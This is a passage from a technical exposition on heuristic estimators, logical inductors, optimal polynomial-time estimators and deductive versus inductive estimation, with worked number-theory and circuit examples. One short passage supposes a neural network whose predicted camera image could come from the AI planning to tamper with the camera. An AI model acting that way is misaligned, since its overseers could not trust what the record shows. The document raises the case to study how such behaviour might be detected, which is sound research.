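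These estimates represent limited observers in general only to the extent that efficient algorithms can't infer more than sum-of-squares proofs can establish. In 2016, Barak hoped that for some problems they could infer nothing more, but he thought the full theory had yet to be discovered. He also saw a connection with the practice of treating the primes as random after allowing for small divisors, as in the twin prime estimate.

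Christiano and colleagues point out that Barak wants estimates that seem reasonable to every observer in a large class fixed in advance. Their heuristic estimator only has to give estimates that are reasonable given the arguments it receives, and they hope this narrower aim will let it handle a wider range of arguments.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy judges an estimate against rival algorithms instead of proofs. A problem consists of a function f, which gives the true answer to each question, and a probability distribution over questions for each size k. For example, the questions of size k might be about numbers with k digits. An efficient algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if every other efficient algorithm Q satisfies

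E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where the averages are over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such power. Without this allowance, Q could always win at a few sizes by memorizing the answers.

An observer minimizes average squared error by reporting the right probability. Suppose 30% of a group of questions have the answer 1, the rest have the answer 0, and the observer cannot tell them apart. An estimate of q for each question then has an average squared error of 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², which is lowest when q is 0.3.

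It follows that no efficient test can predict the errors of an optimal estimator. Suppose that some efficient test S, with values between −1 and 1, had a correlation with the errors, so that E[(P − f)S] = c. We could then correct the estimate by using Q = P − cS, which is also efficient. Its squared error is

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2c² + c²E[S²],

which is lower than P's by at least c². Since P is optimal, c² can be no larger than ε(k), so the correlation must be tiny.

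The converse also holds. If Q is any efficient rival, then Q − P is itself an efficient test. If P's errors are uncorrelated with it, then

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²],

so Q cannot do better than P. Kosoy proves both directions, with technical conditions on the size of the allowance and on how much stored advice the algorithms may use.

One test equals 1 when P is between 0.7 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Because this test cannot predict the errors, between about 70% and 80% of the questions with estimates in that range must have the answer 1. Optimal estimators are therefore calibrated, although the guarantee weakens for ranges that P rarely falls in. The tests play much the same role as the traders in logical induction, but they apply to a distribution of questions at each size, while a trader bets on a sequence of sentences over time.

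In one example from cryptography, the optimal estimate is 1/2. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks two random bit strings, x and y, and publishes y together with the output of a one-way function on x. The problem is to predict whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. If no two inputs give the same output, the published information determines the answer. But Kosoy shows that always answering 1/2 is optimal, because an algorithm with appreciably lower error could guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient algorithm can do this if the function is one-way. They believe that one-way functions exist but have not proved it.

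Optimal estimators follow several of the rules of ordinary probability. Adding optimal estimators for two quantities gives an optimal estimator for their sum. Kosoy also identifies circumstances in which an efficient algorithm cannot use the answer to one question to help with another. He proves that multiplying the two estimates is then optimal, which makes the presumption of independence a theorem in those cases. As with Barak's unicorns, probabilities given a condition have a definite meaning even in cases where the condition fails, if the failure is hard enough to detect.

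### When an optimal estimator exists

Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on how we group the questions. If the only question of each size k is whether the 10ᵏth digit of π is a 7, then an algorithm that always answers 0 has no error at sizes where the digit is not a 7, and one that always answers 1 has no error at the others. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both at every size, so it must be almost exactly right every time, and a constant answer of 1/10 is not good enough. Nobody knows how to calculate these digits in time polynomial in k, so this problem probably has no optimal estimator.

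The answer 1/10 becomes plausible if we change the problem so that the question of size k is about a digit at a random position between 10ᵏ and 2 × 10ᵏ. If no efficient algorithm can predict such digits, always answering 1/10 is optimal. But an estimator that answered 0.9 for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit and 1/10 for all the others would also be optimal, so optimality does not determine the credence for any particular digit. Kosoy proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem agree closely on average, but they can still disagree about rare questions.

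Kosoy has two general existence results, both with a looser allowance for error. The first says that every problem has an optimal estimator if the algorithms may store a short piece of advice for each size. The advice is the best short program for that size, and finding it may be extremely slow or even impossible. The second covers problems where we can efficiently generate questions along with correct or unbiased answers, as we can in the cryptographic example by choosing x and y ourselves. The estimator tries every sufficiently short program on these solved examples, picks the one with the lowest squared error, and uses it on the new question.

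### Accuracy for a chosen set of predictors

Christiano and colleagues tried a similar idea with a smaller set of tests. They wanted to say that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable without having to ask it to estimate its own output. Let Y be a quantity drawn from some distribution of problems, f(Y) its estimate, and X a predictor, which is any other number calculated from the problem. The estimate is X-accurate if

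E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0.

An estimate is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is X-accurate for every predictor X in the set. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness. When X is the constant 1, X-accuracy means that the estimate is right on average. When X is the estimate f(Y) itself, the property is called self-accuracy, and it means that multiplying the estimate by a constant cannot improve it.

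Suppose the problems are sums of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The estimate 3c₂ ignores the first term. It is right on average and self-accurate, but it is not c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Two other estimates behave differently:

| Estimate | Right on average | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
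|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | yes | yes | no | 4 |

The estimate 2c₁ passes all three tests but has the largest error. Accuracy rules out only errors that the chosen predictors could have corrected, and none of these predictors contains the missing 3c₂. When an estimate fails a test, the failure shows how to improve it. For example, adding 2c₁ to the estimate 3c₂ makes it c₁-accurate and, in this case, exactly right.

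An estimate is X-accurate when adding a multiple of X cannot lower its mean squared error. This definition suggests a way to merge arguments. Each argument becomes a program that produces an estimate for any problem in the distribution. Linear regression then finds the weighted sum of these estimates with the lowest mean squared error, and that sum is accurate with respect to all of them. Christiano and colleagues tested this approach on two problems.

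### Products of normal variables

The first problem is to find the average product of several jointly normal variables that each have mean 0. For four variables, the answer is

Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. Each term corresponds to a way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms, and the number soon becomes unmanageable.

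An argument in this setting adds up some of the terms, and it can cover many of them with little computation. For example, we can divide 20 variables into five groups of four, calculate the three-term sum for each group, and multiply the results to get the sum of 243 terms. To define accuracy, Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance independently from the standard normal distribution. Every partial sum is then self-accurate.

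The difficulty comes in merging two partial sums. Suppose there are four variables, giving three terms A, B and C, and that one argument gives A + B and the other gives B + C. Adding these sums would count B twice. Regression gives each sum a weight of 2/3, so the merged estimate is ⅔(A + 2B + C). Its errors are uncorrelated with both partial sums, but a person who could see the individual terms would return A + B + C.

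The regression weights depend on how many terms the two sums share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting these shared terms is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle with clauses such as "p or q or not r". One sum has a term for every way of making the variables true or false. The other has a term for every way of satisfying the clauses separately, even if a variable takes different values in different clauses. The terms that appear in both sums are exactly the puzzle's solutions, so counting the shared terms also counts the solutions.

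Finding an exactly accurate weighted sum is therefore intractable, so Christiano and colleagues also tried approximating the overlap by picking random terms from one sum and checking whether they appear in the other. This method is fast for some sets of arguments but can take exponentially long when two arguments are nearly identical. They expected regression with a penalty on large weights to be faster, but the merged estimate might then no longer be even approximately self-accurate.

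### Permanents

The second problem is to estimate the permanent of an n × n matrix. There are n! ways to choose n entries with exactly one from each row and each column. The permanent is the sum, over all these choices, of the product of the chosen entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. Calculating permanents is #P-hard in general.

The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates. Let r₁ to rₙ be the row totals, t₁ to tₙ the column totals, and s the sum of all the entries:

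- Row-sum estimate: (n!/nⁿ) × r₁r₂…rₙ
- Column-sum estimate: (n!/nⁿ) × t₁t₂…tₙ
- Matrix-sum estimate: (n!/n²ⁿ) × sⁿ

The row-sum estimate takes one entry from each row but leaves out the rule that the entries must be in different columns. The column-sum estimate leaves out the rule about rows, and the matrix-sum estimate leaves out both.

Here regression is easy. For 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are independent standard normal variables, the merged estimate is

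(41 × row-sum + 41 × column-sum − 14 × matrix-sum)/47.

The negative weight can make the merged estimate negative even when the permanent must be positive. For example, if a matrix has 10 in one corner and 0.01 everywhere else, all its entries are positive, so its permanent is positive too (about 0.002). The row-sum and column-sum estimates are also about 0.002, but the matrix-sum estimate is about 8.4, so the merged estimate is about −2.5. A heuristic estimator that respects proofs could not return this once it had the simple argument that a matrix of positive numbers has a positive permanent. Christiano and colleagues considered returning a fixed number for all such matrices, which might restore accuracy but would discard all the information the three estimates give about them.

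They found a more natural way to merge the estimates for these matrices:

row-sum × column-sum / matrix-sum.

The rival merge multiplies the matrix-sum estimate by the ratio of the row-sum estimate to the matrix-sum estimate, to account for the rule about rows, and then makes the same correction for columns. It is never negative when the entries are positive, and it can be much more accurate than the regression merge. For the 3 × 3 multiplication table, with rows 1, 2, 3; 2, 4, 6; and 3, 6, 9, the row-sum and column-sum estimates are both 288 and the matrix-sum estimate is 384. The rival merge gives 288 × 288/384 = 216, which is exactly right, while the regression merge gives about 388.

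But the rival merge is not accurate in the technical sense. Across the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, the permanent averages 0.5, while the rival estimate averages about 0.41 if we count the all-zero matrix as 0. If entries can be negative, the matrix sum can also be 0 when the other two estimates are not, which leaves the formula undefined. Accuracy depends on how much we could gain by adding a correction, but this merge multiplies corrections together, as mathematicians do in the twin prime estimate.

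### Choosing the distribution

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate standard for heuristic estimators. The computational obstacles were one reason, but they thought the greatest limitation might be that someone has to choose the distribution of problems. The weights 41/47 and −14/47 are right for matrices with standard normal entries, and another distribution would generally give different weights. Someone who wants the permanent of one particular matrix may have no reason to prefer either distribution. The researchers wanted an estimator whose answer depended only on the problem and the arguments supplied, but they had no satisfactory property to propose in place of accuracy.

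The results about optimal estimators therefore do not carry over directly to heuristic arguments. For example, the heuristic argument about twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ estimates a single number. We could treat that number as one of the counts below 2ᵏ for different values of k, but then there is only one question of each size, and an optimal estimator would have to be almost exactly right. We could instead ask about random intervals, but we would have to choose how to draw them, and accuracy on average over those intervals would guarantee little about this count. The argument about remainders and small primes is the same whichever set of questions we choose.

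## Learning from a track record or reasoning from structure

A logical inductor adopts a pattern after traders have made money from it. Optimal estimators are also defined by their results, specifically their errors across a whole family of questions. A heuristic estimator is supposed to respond to an argument when it first receives it, before anyone knows whether arguments of that kind tend to be right. But if a program predicted mathematical facts well enough, it isn't obvious what heuristic arguments would add.

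### Two directions of inference

Wu calls an estimate deductive if it is based on structural properties of the quantity in question, and inductive if it generalizes from a few observed cases to others like them. Under these definitions, a proof by mathematical induction is deductive despite its name, because it shows that if the property holds for one whole number, it also holds for the next.

Goldbach's conjecture has support of both kinds. People have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, which is an inductive reason to believe the conjecture. The deductive reason comes from the density of the primes. By the simplest estimate, an even number near 10¹⁸ should be the sum of two primes in about 300 trillion ways, so it would be very odd if some number of that size had none.

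A boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1, illustrates the difference. Suppose a circuit C reads two whole numbers a and b, and returns 0 if a² + b² leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 1 otherwise. We could run C on 1,000 random inputs, get a 1 every time, and conclude that C nearly always returns 1. Or we could notice that a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2, and C always returns 1.

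Christiano and colleagues picture three levels, with the definition of C at the top, facts about C that follow from it (such as the one about squares) in the middle, and individual outputs at the bottom. Deduction works downwards. An inductive reasoner starts from some of the outputs, infers that some fact higher up makes 1s common, and predicts the remaining outputs without having to identify that fact.

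They take the picture from causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In such a model, one can reason forwards from a cause to its probable effects, or backwards, using Bayes' rule to infer a cause from an effect. This is only an analogy, because nothing about C is random. They expect most realistic reasoning to go in both directions.

### A thousand sevens

The two methods can give very different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose a function f assigns a digit from 0 to 9 to each of 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and we want the sum of these digits. Without any heuristic arguments about f, a heuristic estimator would give each digit an expectation of 4.5, for a total of about 5.2 × 10⁷⁷. Now suppose someone calculates f for 1,000 random inputs and gets 7 every time.

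A deductive estimator replaces one 4.5 with a 7 for each result, so 1,000 results raise its estimate by 2,500, which is negligible compared with 10⁷⁷. An inductive reasoner concludes that the other digits are probably 7s too, and raises its estimate to about 8.1 × 10⁷⁷. The inductive reasoner is surely closer to the truth, since a run of 1,000 sevens would have a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if all digits were equally likely.

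Christiano and colleagues point out that the updates also differ in kind. The deductive update is the same size for the first 7 and the thousandth, while the inductive update shrinks as the pattern becomes familiar. The inductive update also depends on how someone chose the inputs. If an assistant had searched for inputs where f is 7, we should infer little about the other inputs. The deductive estimate would still rise by exactly 2.5 for each 7, because these digits are terms of the sum however they were found.

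Likewise, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues specify that proving the value of one digit in the sum of twenty digits of square roots should leave the estimates of the other nineteen unchanged.

Wu gives a formula for circuits. Suppose that C takes n bits, and that an argument lists its outputs on 100 different inputs. A deductive estimator that has no other information should put the share of inputs on which C returns 1 at

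(½ × (2ⁿ − 100) + number of 1s observed) / 2ⁿ.

If all 100 sampled outputs are 1s and n is 20, the heuristic estimate is 0.50005. If n is only 7, the estimate is 0.89, because the sample covers 100 of the 128 inputs. So the two methods nearly agree when the sample includes nearly every input.

Sampling would be inductive even without randomness. We could replace the random inputs with f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, where f is a fixed function whose outputs look random. Christiano and colleagues note the widely held belief that, for some such functions, the estimate would still converge to the right answer for every circuit. The procedure would then involve no chance, and we would know just as little about why C returns 1.

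Wu makes the point with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from a random string. If the short strings are short enough, one can try all of them and average the results. This calculation uses no randomness, but it still generalizes from a selection of inputs to the rest. Wu also does not object to a little random sampling inside a deductive calculation, for instance to estimate an integral in two variables. In so few dimensions, the samples can cover almost the whole range, so there is hardly anything left to generalize to.

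### Showing an inductor the twin-prime argument

Christiano and colleagues say that earlier formal accounts of logical uncertainty, including logical induction, would not automatically recognize a good heuristic argument. Their example is the twin prime conjecture. A logical inductor given the argument from the density of the primes would not raise its probability for the conjecture in response, although it would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had predicted well. They make this claim in only one sentence, but one can check both parts against the definition of a logical inductor.

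A logical inductor's only input is a list of theorems. Several steps of the twin-prime argument are theorems, such as the prime number theorem and the fact that x + 2 is odd when x is an odd prime, and the deductive process will eventually list them. The step that multiplies the two probabilities is not a theorem. The algorithm has no rule for taking that step, and its prices change only when traders change their orders.

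The second half needs a trader that runs a heuristic estimator. Suppose G is a fast program that handles arguments about small primes. Each day, the trader writes down the day's sentence, constructs the argument about it, and calculates G's probability. It buys if the price is clearly below that probability and sells if it is clearly above, changing its orders gradually as the gap widens. It also has to limit its losses. In one of their proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues have the trader add up its shares in all the sentences it cannot yet confirm as settled and keep the total from exceeding one share.

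We can construct a series of sentences to show how such a trader would earn money. For day n, let N be 2^(2ⁿ), and let the sentence be "among the first ln²N numbers above N, there is a prime p for which p + 2n is also prime". A trader can write this sentence down quickly, but N has about 2ⁿ binary digits, so the trader has no time to search for the primes by known methods.

Multiplying the densities gives one expected pair in each interval. The correction for small primes raises this to 1.32 if the difference is a power of 2. If 3 divides the difference, then p + 2n is never a multiple of 3 unless p is, which doubles the expected number to at least 2.64. If the pairs occur like independent chance events, as the heuristic suggests, the probability of finding at least one is about 73% when the difference is a power of 2 and at least 93% when it is a multiple of 3. The average over all n is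 about 83%.

A market that had learned only the overall frequency would price every sentence at about 83 cents. The trader would buy when n is a multiple of 3 and sell when n is a power of 2, gaining about 10 cents a share or more on average. If the argument about small primes is right, these profits would grow without limit if the mispricing continued. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to change until this trader can no longer gain from them.

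In this sense an inductor does come to trust the argument, including in new cases. Each difference appears only once in the series, so the inductor could not learn the right price for a difference of 2,022 from earlier sentences about 2,022. But the prices would not reveal whether a trader using the argument had set them, because many traders that each used a simpler pattern, such as that multiples of 3 do well, or multiples of 5, could together produce much the same prices.

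The trader needs a long series of similar sentences, because one good bet earns only a finite amount. Unlike an estimator, it also has to find its own arguments efficiently. In this series, the same method supplies the argument every day. Many conjectures in number theory each need their own argument, and a trader could bet on them only if it could find those arguments quickly.

The third requirement, settlement, takes the longest to meet. The sentence for day 10 concerns numbers with about 1,000 binary digits, and its proof or disproof could easily run to a million characters. If the deductive process lists theorems with proofs of up to n characters on day n, a bet on that sentence would stay open until about day 1,000,000. By then, the day's sentence concerns numbers with 2^1,000,000 binary digits. A trader allowed only one open share would have completed a single bet and would wait vastly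 longer for the second to settle. This is consistent with the theorems about logical inductors, which guarantee what happens eventually but set no deadlines.

A related theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, unbiasedness from feedback, has a similar restriction. The average error of the prices over a selection of sentences tends to zero if a program has time to find out whether each selected sentence is true before the inductor prices the next. To meet this condition for this series of primes, the selection would have to skip almost every day.

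The twin prime conjecture itself is harder for the trader than any sentence in the series. It is a single sentence that no finite calculation could confirm or refute, so a bet on it might never be settled. A trader that had made money betting on intervals could put some of its winnings into the conjecture and push up the price. But unless someone proves the conjecture, the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require the price to end up near a dollar.

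Christiano and colleagues see themselves as reasoners in the inductor's position. They take heuristic arguments seriously partly because these have often predicted well, and they aim to write down the rule that a reasoner with this experience has learned to follow. They add that a neural network trained to predict the truth of mathematical statements may also eventually become a good heuristic estimator. They would still want to know what the network had learned, and they could not get that from a description of its training. They accept that induction can lead to the right estimates, but object that it leaves the method of estimation unstated.

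### Inductive evidence as input to an estimator

A heuristic estimator could also learn from examples. The definition only requires a program that takes an expression and returns a best guess, so a program that estimates C by running C on random inputs qualifies. Christiano and colleagues consider an estimator that accepts arguments such as "the first 10¹⁰⁰ cases hold, so give the general statement a probability of 50%". They remark that it would not be easy to accept such arguments and still meet the six conditions on an estimator.

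The presumption of independence seems to be part of the problem. An estimator that is given 1,000 sevens and changes its estimate for all the other digits has treated the digits as related, although no argument connects them. The run of sevens could count as a reason in itself, but its strength would depend on how someone chose the 1,000 inputs, which a set of arguments does not include.

An estimator that ignores all inductive evidence can also go wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that twin primes stop appearing beyond some point. Suppose that mathematicians check 10,000 consecutive primes of about 100 digits and find that p + 2 is composite every time. Under the corrected heuristic, each of these primes had about a 0.57% chance of starting a twin pair, so there should have been about 57 pairs, and the chance of finding none was about 1 in 10²⁵. A strictly deductive estimator would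 lower its estimate of the number of twin prime pairs by about 57 and still give the next prime a 0.57% chance. Christiano and colleagues agree that nobody should keep betting at those odds, and that at some point the inductive inference has to override the deductive estimate.

They propose using deduction to reach a starting estimate, which serves as a Bayesian prior would, and then adjusting it with observations. They concentrate on the deductive part because they think others have done less to formalize it, and because they doubt that any simple set of rules covers all reasoning about uncertain quantities. They also want to understand why systems such as neural networks behave as they do, and they think the deductive part is the one that matters for this.

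### How often a circuit returns 1, and why

A good sample is strong evidence about frequency. If the circuit C returned 0 on at least one input in 100, the chance of getting 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs would be at most about 1 in 23,000. This holds however the circuit is designed. Christiano and colleagues concede that such a sample is much more convincing than a heuristic estimate, which might have missed something important. Wu makes a similar point about inductive arguments in general, especially those with a guarantee like this one.

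C always returns 1 because of the remainders that squares leave, but the sample does not show this. Someone who knows the reason can predict what would happen if we changed the circuit. If we replaced b² with b⁴, C would still always return 1, because b⁴ is also a square. If we added a third square, it would not, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Someone who had only the 1,000 outputs would have to sample each new circuit from scratch.

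Christiano and colleagues sharpen the contrast with obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how. Sampling is unaffected, because it uses only the outputs. Proving that the circuit always returns 1 becomes infeasible for anyone who has only the rewritten version, and they give an argument for this that rests on two cryptographic assumptions:

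1. Assume that once two circuits with the same outputs have been obfuscated, no efficient method can tell them apart. Assume also that there is a suitable one-way function.
2. Use the one-way function to build a circuit C′ that agrees with C, except that it may return 0 on one secret input. Whether there is such an input depends on a value that one could find only by reversing the function.
3. If there is no secret input, C and C′ have the same outputs, so nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
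4. Nobody can tell a C′ that has a secret input from one that does not. It follows that nobody can tell the obfuscated C from a circuit that returns 0 exactly once.

An efficient program that could prove that the obfuscated C always returns 1 could also distinguish it from the circuit with the exception, for which no valid proof exists. Finding a proof would require undoing the obfuscation and recovering the structure. Random sampling gives practically the same result for both circuits, since 1,000 tries have almost no chance of hitting the one exceptional input among 2²⁵⁶.

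Validity and certainty do not make an argument an explanation. Wu notes that there are ways to obfuscate a proof so that nobody can tell which of two equally long proofs of the same theorem it came from. The obfuscated proof is still valid, but it conceals the original reasoning. Wu would not call such proofs deductive, and he is unsure whether the method works for constructive proofs, which he otherwise counts as deductive.

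A long enough proof can be unenlightening even when everyone can read it. One can always prove that C returns 1 on every input by trying every input. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an explanation, but a very bad one, and suggest a rough score for the quality of an argument π that explains a statement φ:

log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of the argument. The first term measures how surprising φ remains once we have the argument. The second is a penalty for how surprising the argument itself is, with each step treated as one more coincidence. They compare it to judging a scientific hypothesis by adding the logarithm of its prior probability to that of the probability it gives the data.

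Suppose that C takes 20 bits, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and that we measure length in bits and take logarithms to base 2. With no argument, we treat each output as a fair coin toss, so the probability that they are all 1s is 2^−1,048,576 and the score is −1,048,576. The exhaustive proof raises the probability to 1 but needs at least one bit per input, so its score is no better. If the proof about squares takes 1,000 bits, it scores −1,000. A heuristic argument of 500 bits that left φ with a probability of 1/8 would score −500 − 3 = −503, which is better than the proof about squares.

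A list of 1,000 observed outputs does not improve the score, because it removes 1,000 coin tosses from the calculation but takes at least 1,000 bits to write down. This holds only if G is deductive. An estimator that generalized from examples might give φ a probability of 1/2 after the same list. The list would then score about −1,001, almost the same as the proof about squares. So we cannot use the score to define an explanation unless we already have an estimator that responds only to explanations. Christiano and colleagues do not defend the formula in this form, since the length of an argument is a crude measure of how surprising it is.

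They care about the distinction partly because of a case in machine learning. Suppose a neural network predicts that a camera will record a smiling human face. The network may have calculated that a smiling person will be in the room, or that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows one. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, and a record of accurate pictures is equally good evidence for either explanation.

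A logical inductor could price statements about the network's output accurately without distinguishing the two cases. One could have it price "there will be a person in the room" instead, but if the camera is the only record, no bet on that sentence ever pays out. Christiano and colleagues hope that a deductive estimator could tell the cases apart, because different arguments would account for the prediction in each, but they say it is not obvious that heuristic arguments will achieve this.

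One can reply that for many purposes a prediction is enough. Someone betting on a remote digit of π needs only the right odds, and an engineer who wants to know how often a circuit returns 1 can run it. The reply is stronger because nobody has defined the alternative. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Wu can say formally what separates a deductive estimator from an inductive one, or what makes an argument an explanation. Even the favourite example, the twin primes, is unclear. Christiano and colleagues think that if there are infinitely many twin primes, the densities described by the heuristic argument are probably the reason. But they allow that a true statement can have more than one sufficient reason, as "A or B" does when A and B are both true.

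One reason to use deduction, which doesn't depend on the idea of explanation, is that some quantities are too small to estimate by sampling. If the circuit C returns 1 on a share of either 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹² of its inputs, it would take about 2²⁵⁶ random inputs to find out which. We could instead find out from a short argument that C returns 1 only when 256 apparently unrelated bits inside it are all 1s.

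Other quantities involve cases too large to check. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider the interval from e^N to e^N + 1,000N, where N is a billion. The numbers in it have about 434 million digits, so testing even one for primality would be an enormous calculation. The density of the primes suggests that the interval contains about 1,000 primes, and the researchers are quite confident that the count is between 500 and 2,000. An inductive reasoner could reach a similar figure by counting primes among much smaller numbers and extrapolating, but it would have to assume that the trend continues that far.

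## Which coherence and self-prediction results carry over

A logical inductor and a heuristic estimator are both supposed to produce mutually consistent numbers, but an inductor has unlimited time to remove inconsistencies, while an estimator must be consistent from the start. Many of the laws that inductors obey in the long run resemble conditions that Christiano's group wants an estimator to meet. If the proofs also carried over, much of the work of finding an estimator would already be done.

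### Coherent eventually or coherent at once

A logical inductor's price for each sentence A converges to a limit P_∞(A), and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limits are coherent. For example, if the axioms rule out A and B both being true, then P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

If the final prices were not coherent, a trader could profit without limit. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and prices settle near 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Once the deductive process has listed "not both A and B", a trader can sell one share each of A and B for 70 cents and buy a share of "A or B" for 60 cents. In every plausible world, the "A or B" share pays exactly what the trader owes on the other two, so the trader gains 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

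An inductor's prices also become consistent with one another across long series of claims, which coherence in the limit does not guarantee. Suppose an efficient program lists several sentences for each day, and the axioms prove that exactly one of each day's sentences is true. The sum of their prices on that day then approaches 1 as the days go by, even if finding the true one takes far longer. If exactly three out of seven are true each day, the sum approaches 3. But the sum can still be wrong on any particular day.

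An estimator has to satisfy linearity exactly for every set of arguments, including the empty one, while an inductor satisfies it only approximately. An inductor assigns prices only to sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues define its expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 on day n, written E_n(X), as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If an efficient program lists quantities X_n, Y_n and Z_n, and Z_n is provably the sum of X_n and Y_n, then E_n(X_n) + E_n(Y_n) − E_n(Z_n) approaches 0.

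Neither standard implies the other. An inductor's prices agree with every theorem in the limit, while an estimator must agree only with the proofs in Π. But the estimator must agree with those proofs immediately, however few other arguments it has.

### A square with a negative average

Covariance propagation, which follows means and covariances through an arithmetic circuit, can fail this test when it tracks only some of the covariances. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to 0. The variance of X − 2Y + Z, which is also the average of its square, is

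1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

The method therefore estimates −1.2, although anyone can prove that a square is never negative.

The mistake is to treat X and Z as unrelated when both follow Y so closely. Their covariance has to lie between 0.62 and 1, because any other value would make the average of some squared quantity negative. Christiano and colleagues favour the guess that maximizes entropy, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The variance is then −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. This guess still relies on a presumption of independence, but a better-informed one, which is that the parts of X and Z that Y leaves unexplained are unrelated to each other.

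Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 would not be a good repair. Christiano and colleagues object that it discards the information behind the estimate and puts the answer at the edge of what is possible. A simple version also breaks linearity, because the estimate for the square would be 0 while the estimates for its terms still added up to −1.2. We could restore linearity by raising the covariance of X and Z to 0.6, but then the estimate for the square of X − 1.8Y + Z would be −0.04.

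The error can grow with the size of the problem. Suppose we have a chain of 100 quantities, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the next, and we add them up with alternating signs. If we track only the covariances between neighbours, the estimated variance of the total is 100 − 178.2 = −78.2. The maximum-entropy guess gives quantities k steps apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ, which makes the variance about 5.8.

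For covariances, tracking every pair avoids the problem, and the extra time is manageable. Christiano and colleagues know of no comparable remedy for interactions among many quantities. Even a single quantity can produce an impossible estimate. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0, and a fourth cumulant of 100. If we set the unknown sixth cumulant to 0, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is −9,085, although a square cannot have a negative average. (Christiano and colleagues drop a small term and get −8,485.) Maximizing entropy does not help, because no distribution with these first five cumulants has the greatest entropy. One can always raise the entropy slightly by giving a smaller probability to a more extreme value, and the sixth cumulant then grows without limit.

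### Linearity and respect for proofs in boolean circuits

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers linearity and respect for proofs together in boolean circuits, where the task is to estimate how often a circuit returns 1. A small circuit from Christiano and colleagues shows how the two conditions work together. It has three input bits, and it returns 1 when exactly one of two gates, a and b, does. Each gate returns 1 on three of the eight possible inputs. "Exactly one" equals a + b − 2ab, so if we presume that the gates are independent, the estimate is

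3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 9/64 = 30/64,

or about 47%. In fact the gates share an input and both return 1 on two of the eight inputs, so the true figure is 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 25%. An estimator that is linear and respects proofs has to move to 25% once it has proofs of that formula and of the averages of a, b and ab. It needs no separate argument about the circuit's output.

The two conditions are easy to meet together if we ask for little else. One rule that meets them has three steps:

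1. Write every expression as a weighted sum of simpler pieces, such as products, and give each piece a default estimate.
2. Read each proof in Π as an inequality that the estimates must satisfy.
3. If the defaults break any of these inequalities, replace them with the nearest set of estimates that satisfies them all.

The rule is linear because it builds every estimate from the same pieces. The third step is always possible because the true values satisfy every inequality.

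But this rule can give unreasonable estimates. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose the arguments in Π establish the known variances and covariances and that the relevant squares are never negative. The rule then raises the covariance of X and Z from 0 to 0.62. At that value, X − 1.8Y + Z has a variance of 0, as if X + Z were always 1.8 times Y. No argument in Π supports that relationship. Linearity and respect for proofs therefore leave out much of what makes an estimate reasonable, and Neyman then considers further requirements.

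### How traders would punish the error

The same mistake can be expressed as market prices. Suppose a slow program produces three numbers x, y and z each day, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1 as far as anyone can tell. Two of the numbers with a covariance of 0.9 then differ 5% of the time, and two with a covariance of 0 differ half the time. The faulty estimates correspond to prices of 5 cents for "x ≠ y", 5 cents for "y ≠ z" and 50 cents for "x ≠ z".

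If x differs from z, then y must differ from at least one of them. A trader can therefore buy one share each of "x ≠ y" and "y ≠ z" for 10 cents in total and sell one share of "x ≠ z" for 50 cents. If the trader has to pay a dollar on "x ≠ z", at least one of the shares it bought pays a dollar too, so the trader keeps at least 40 cents.

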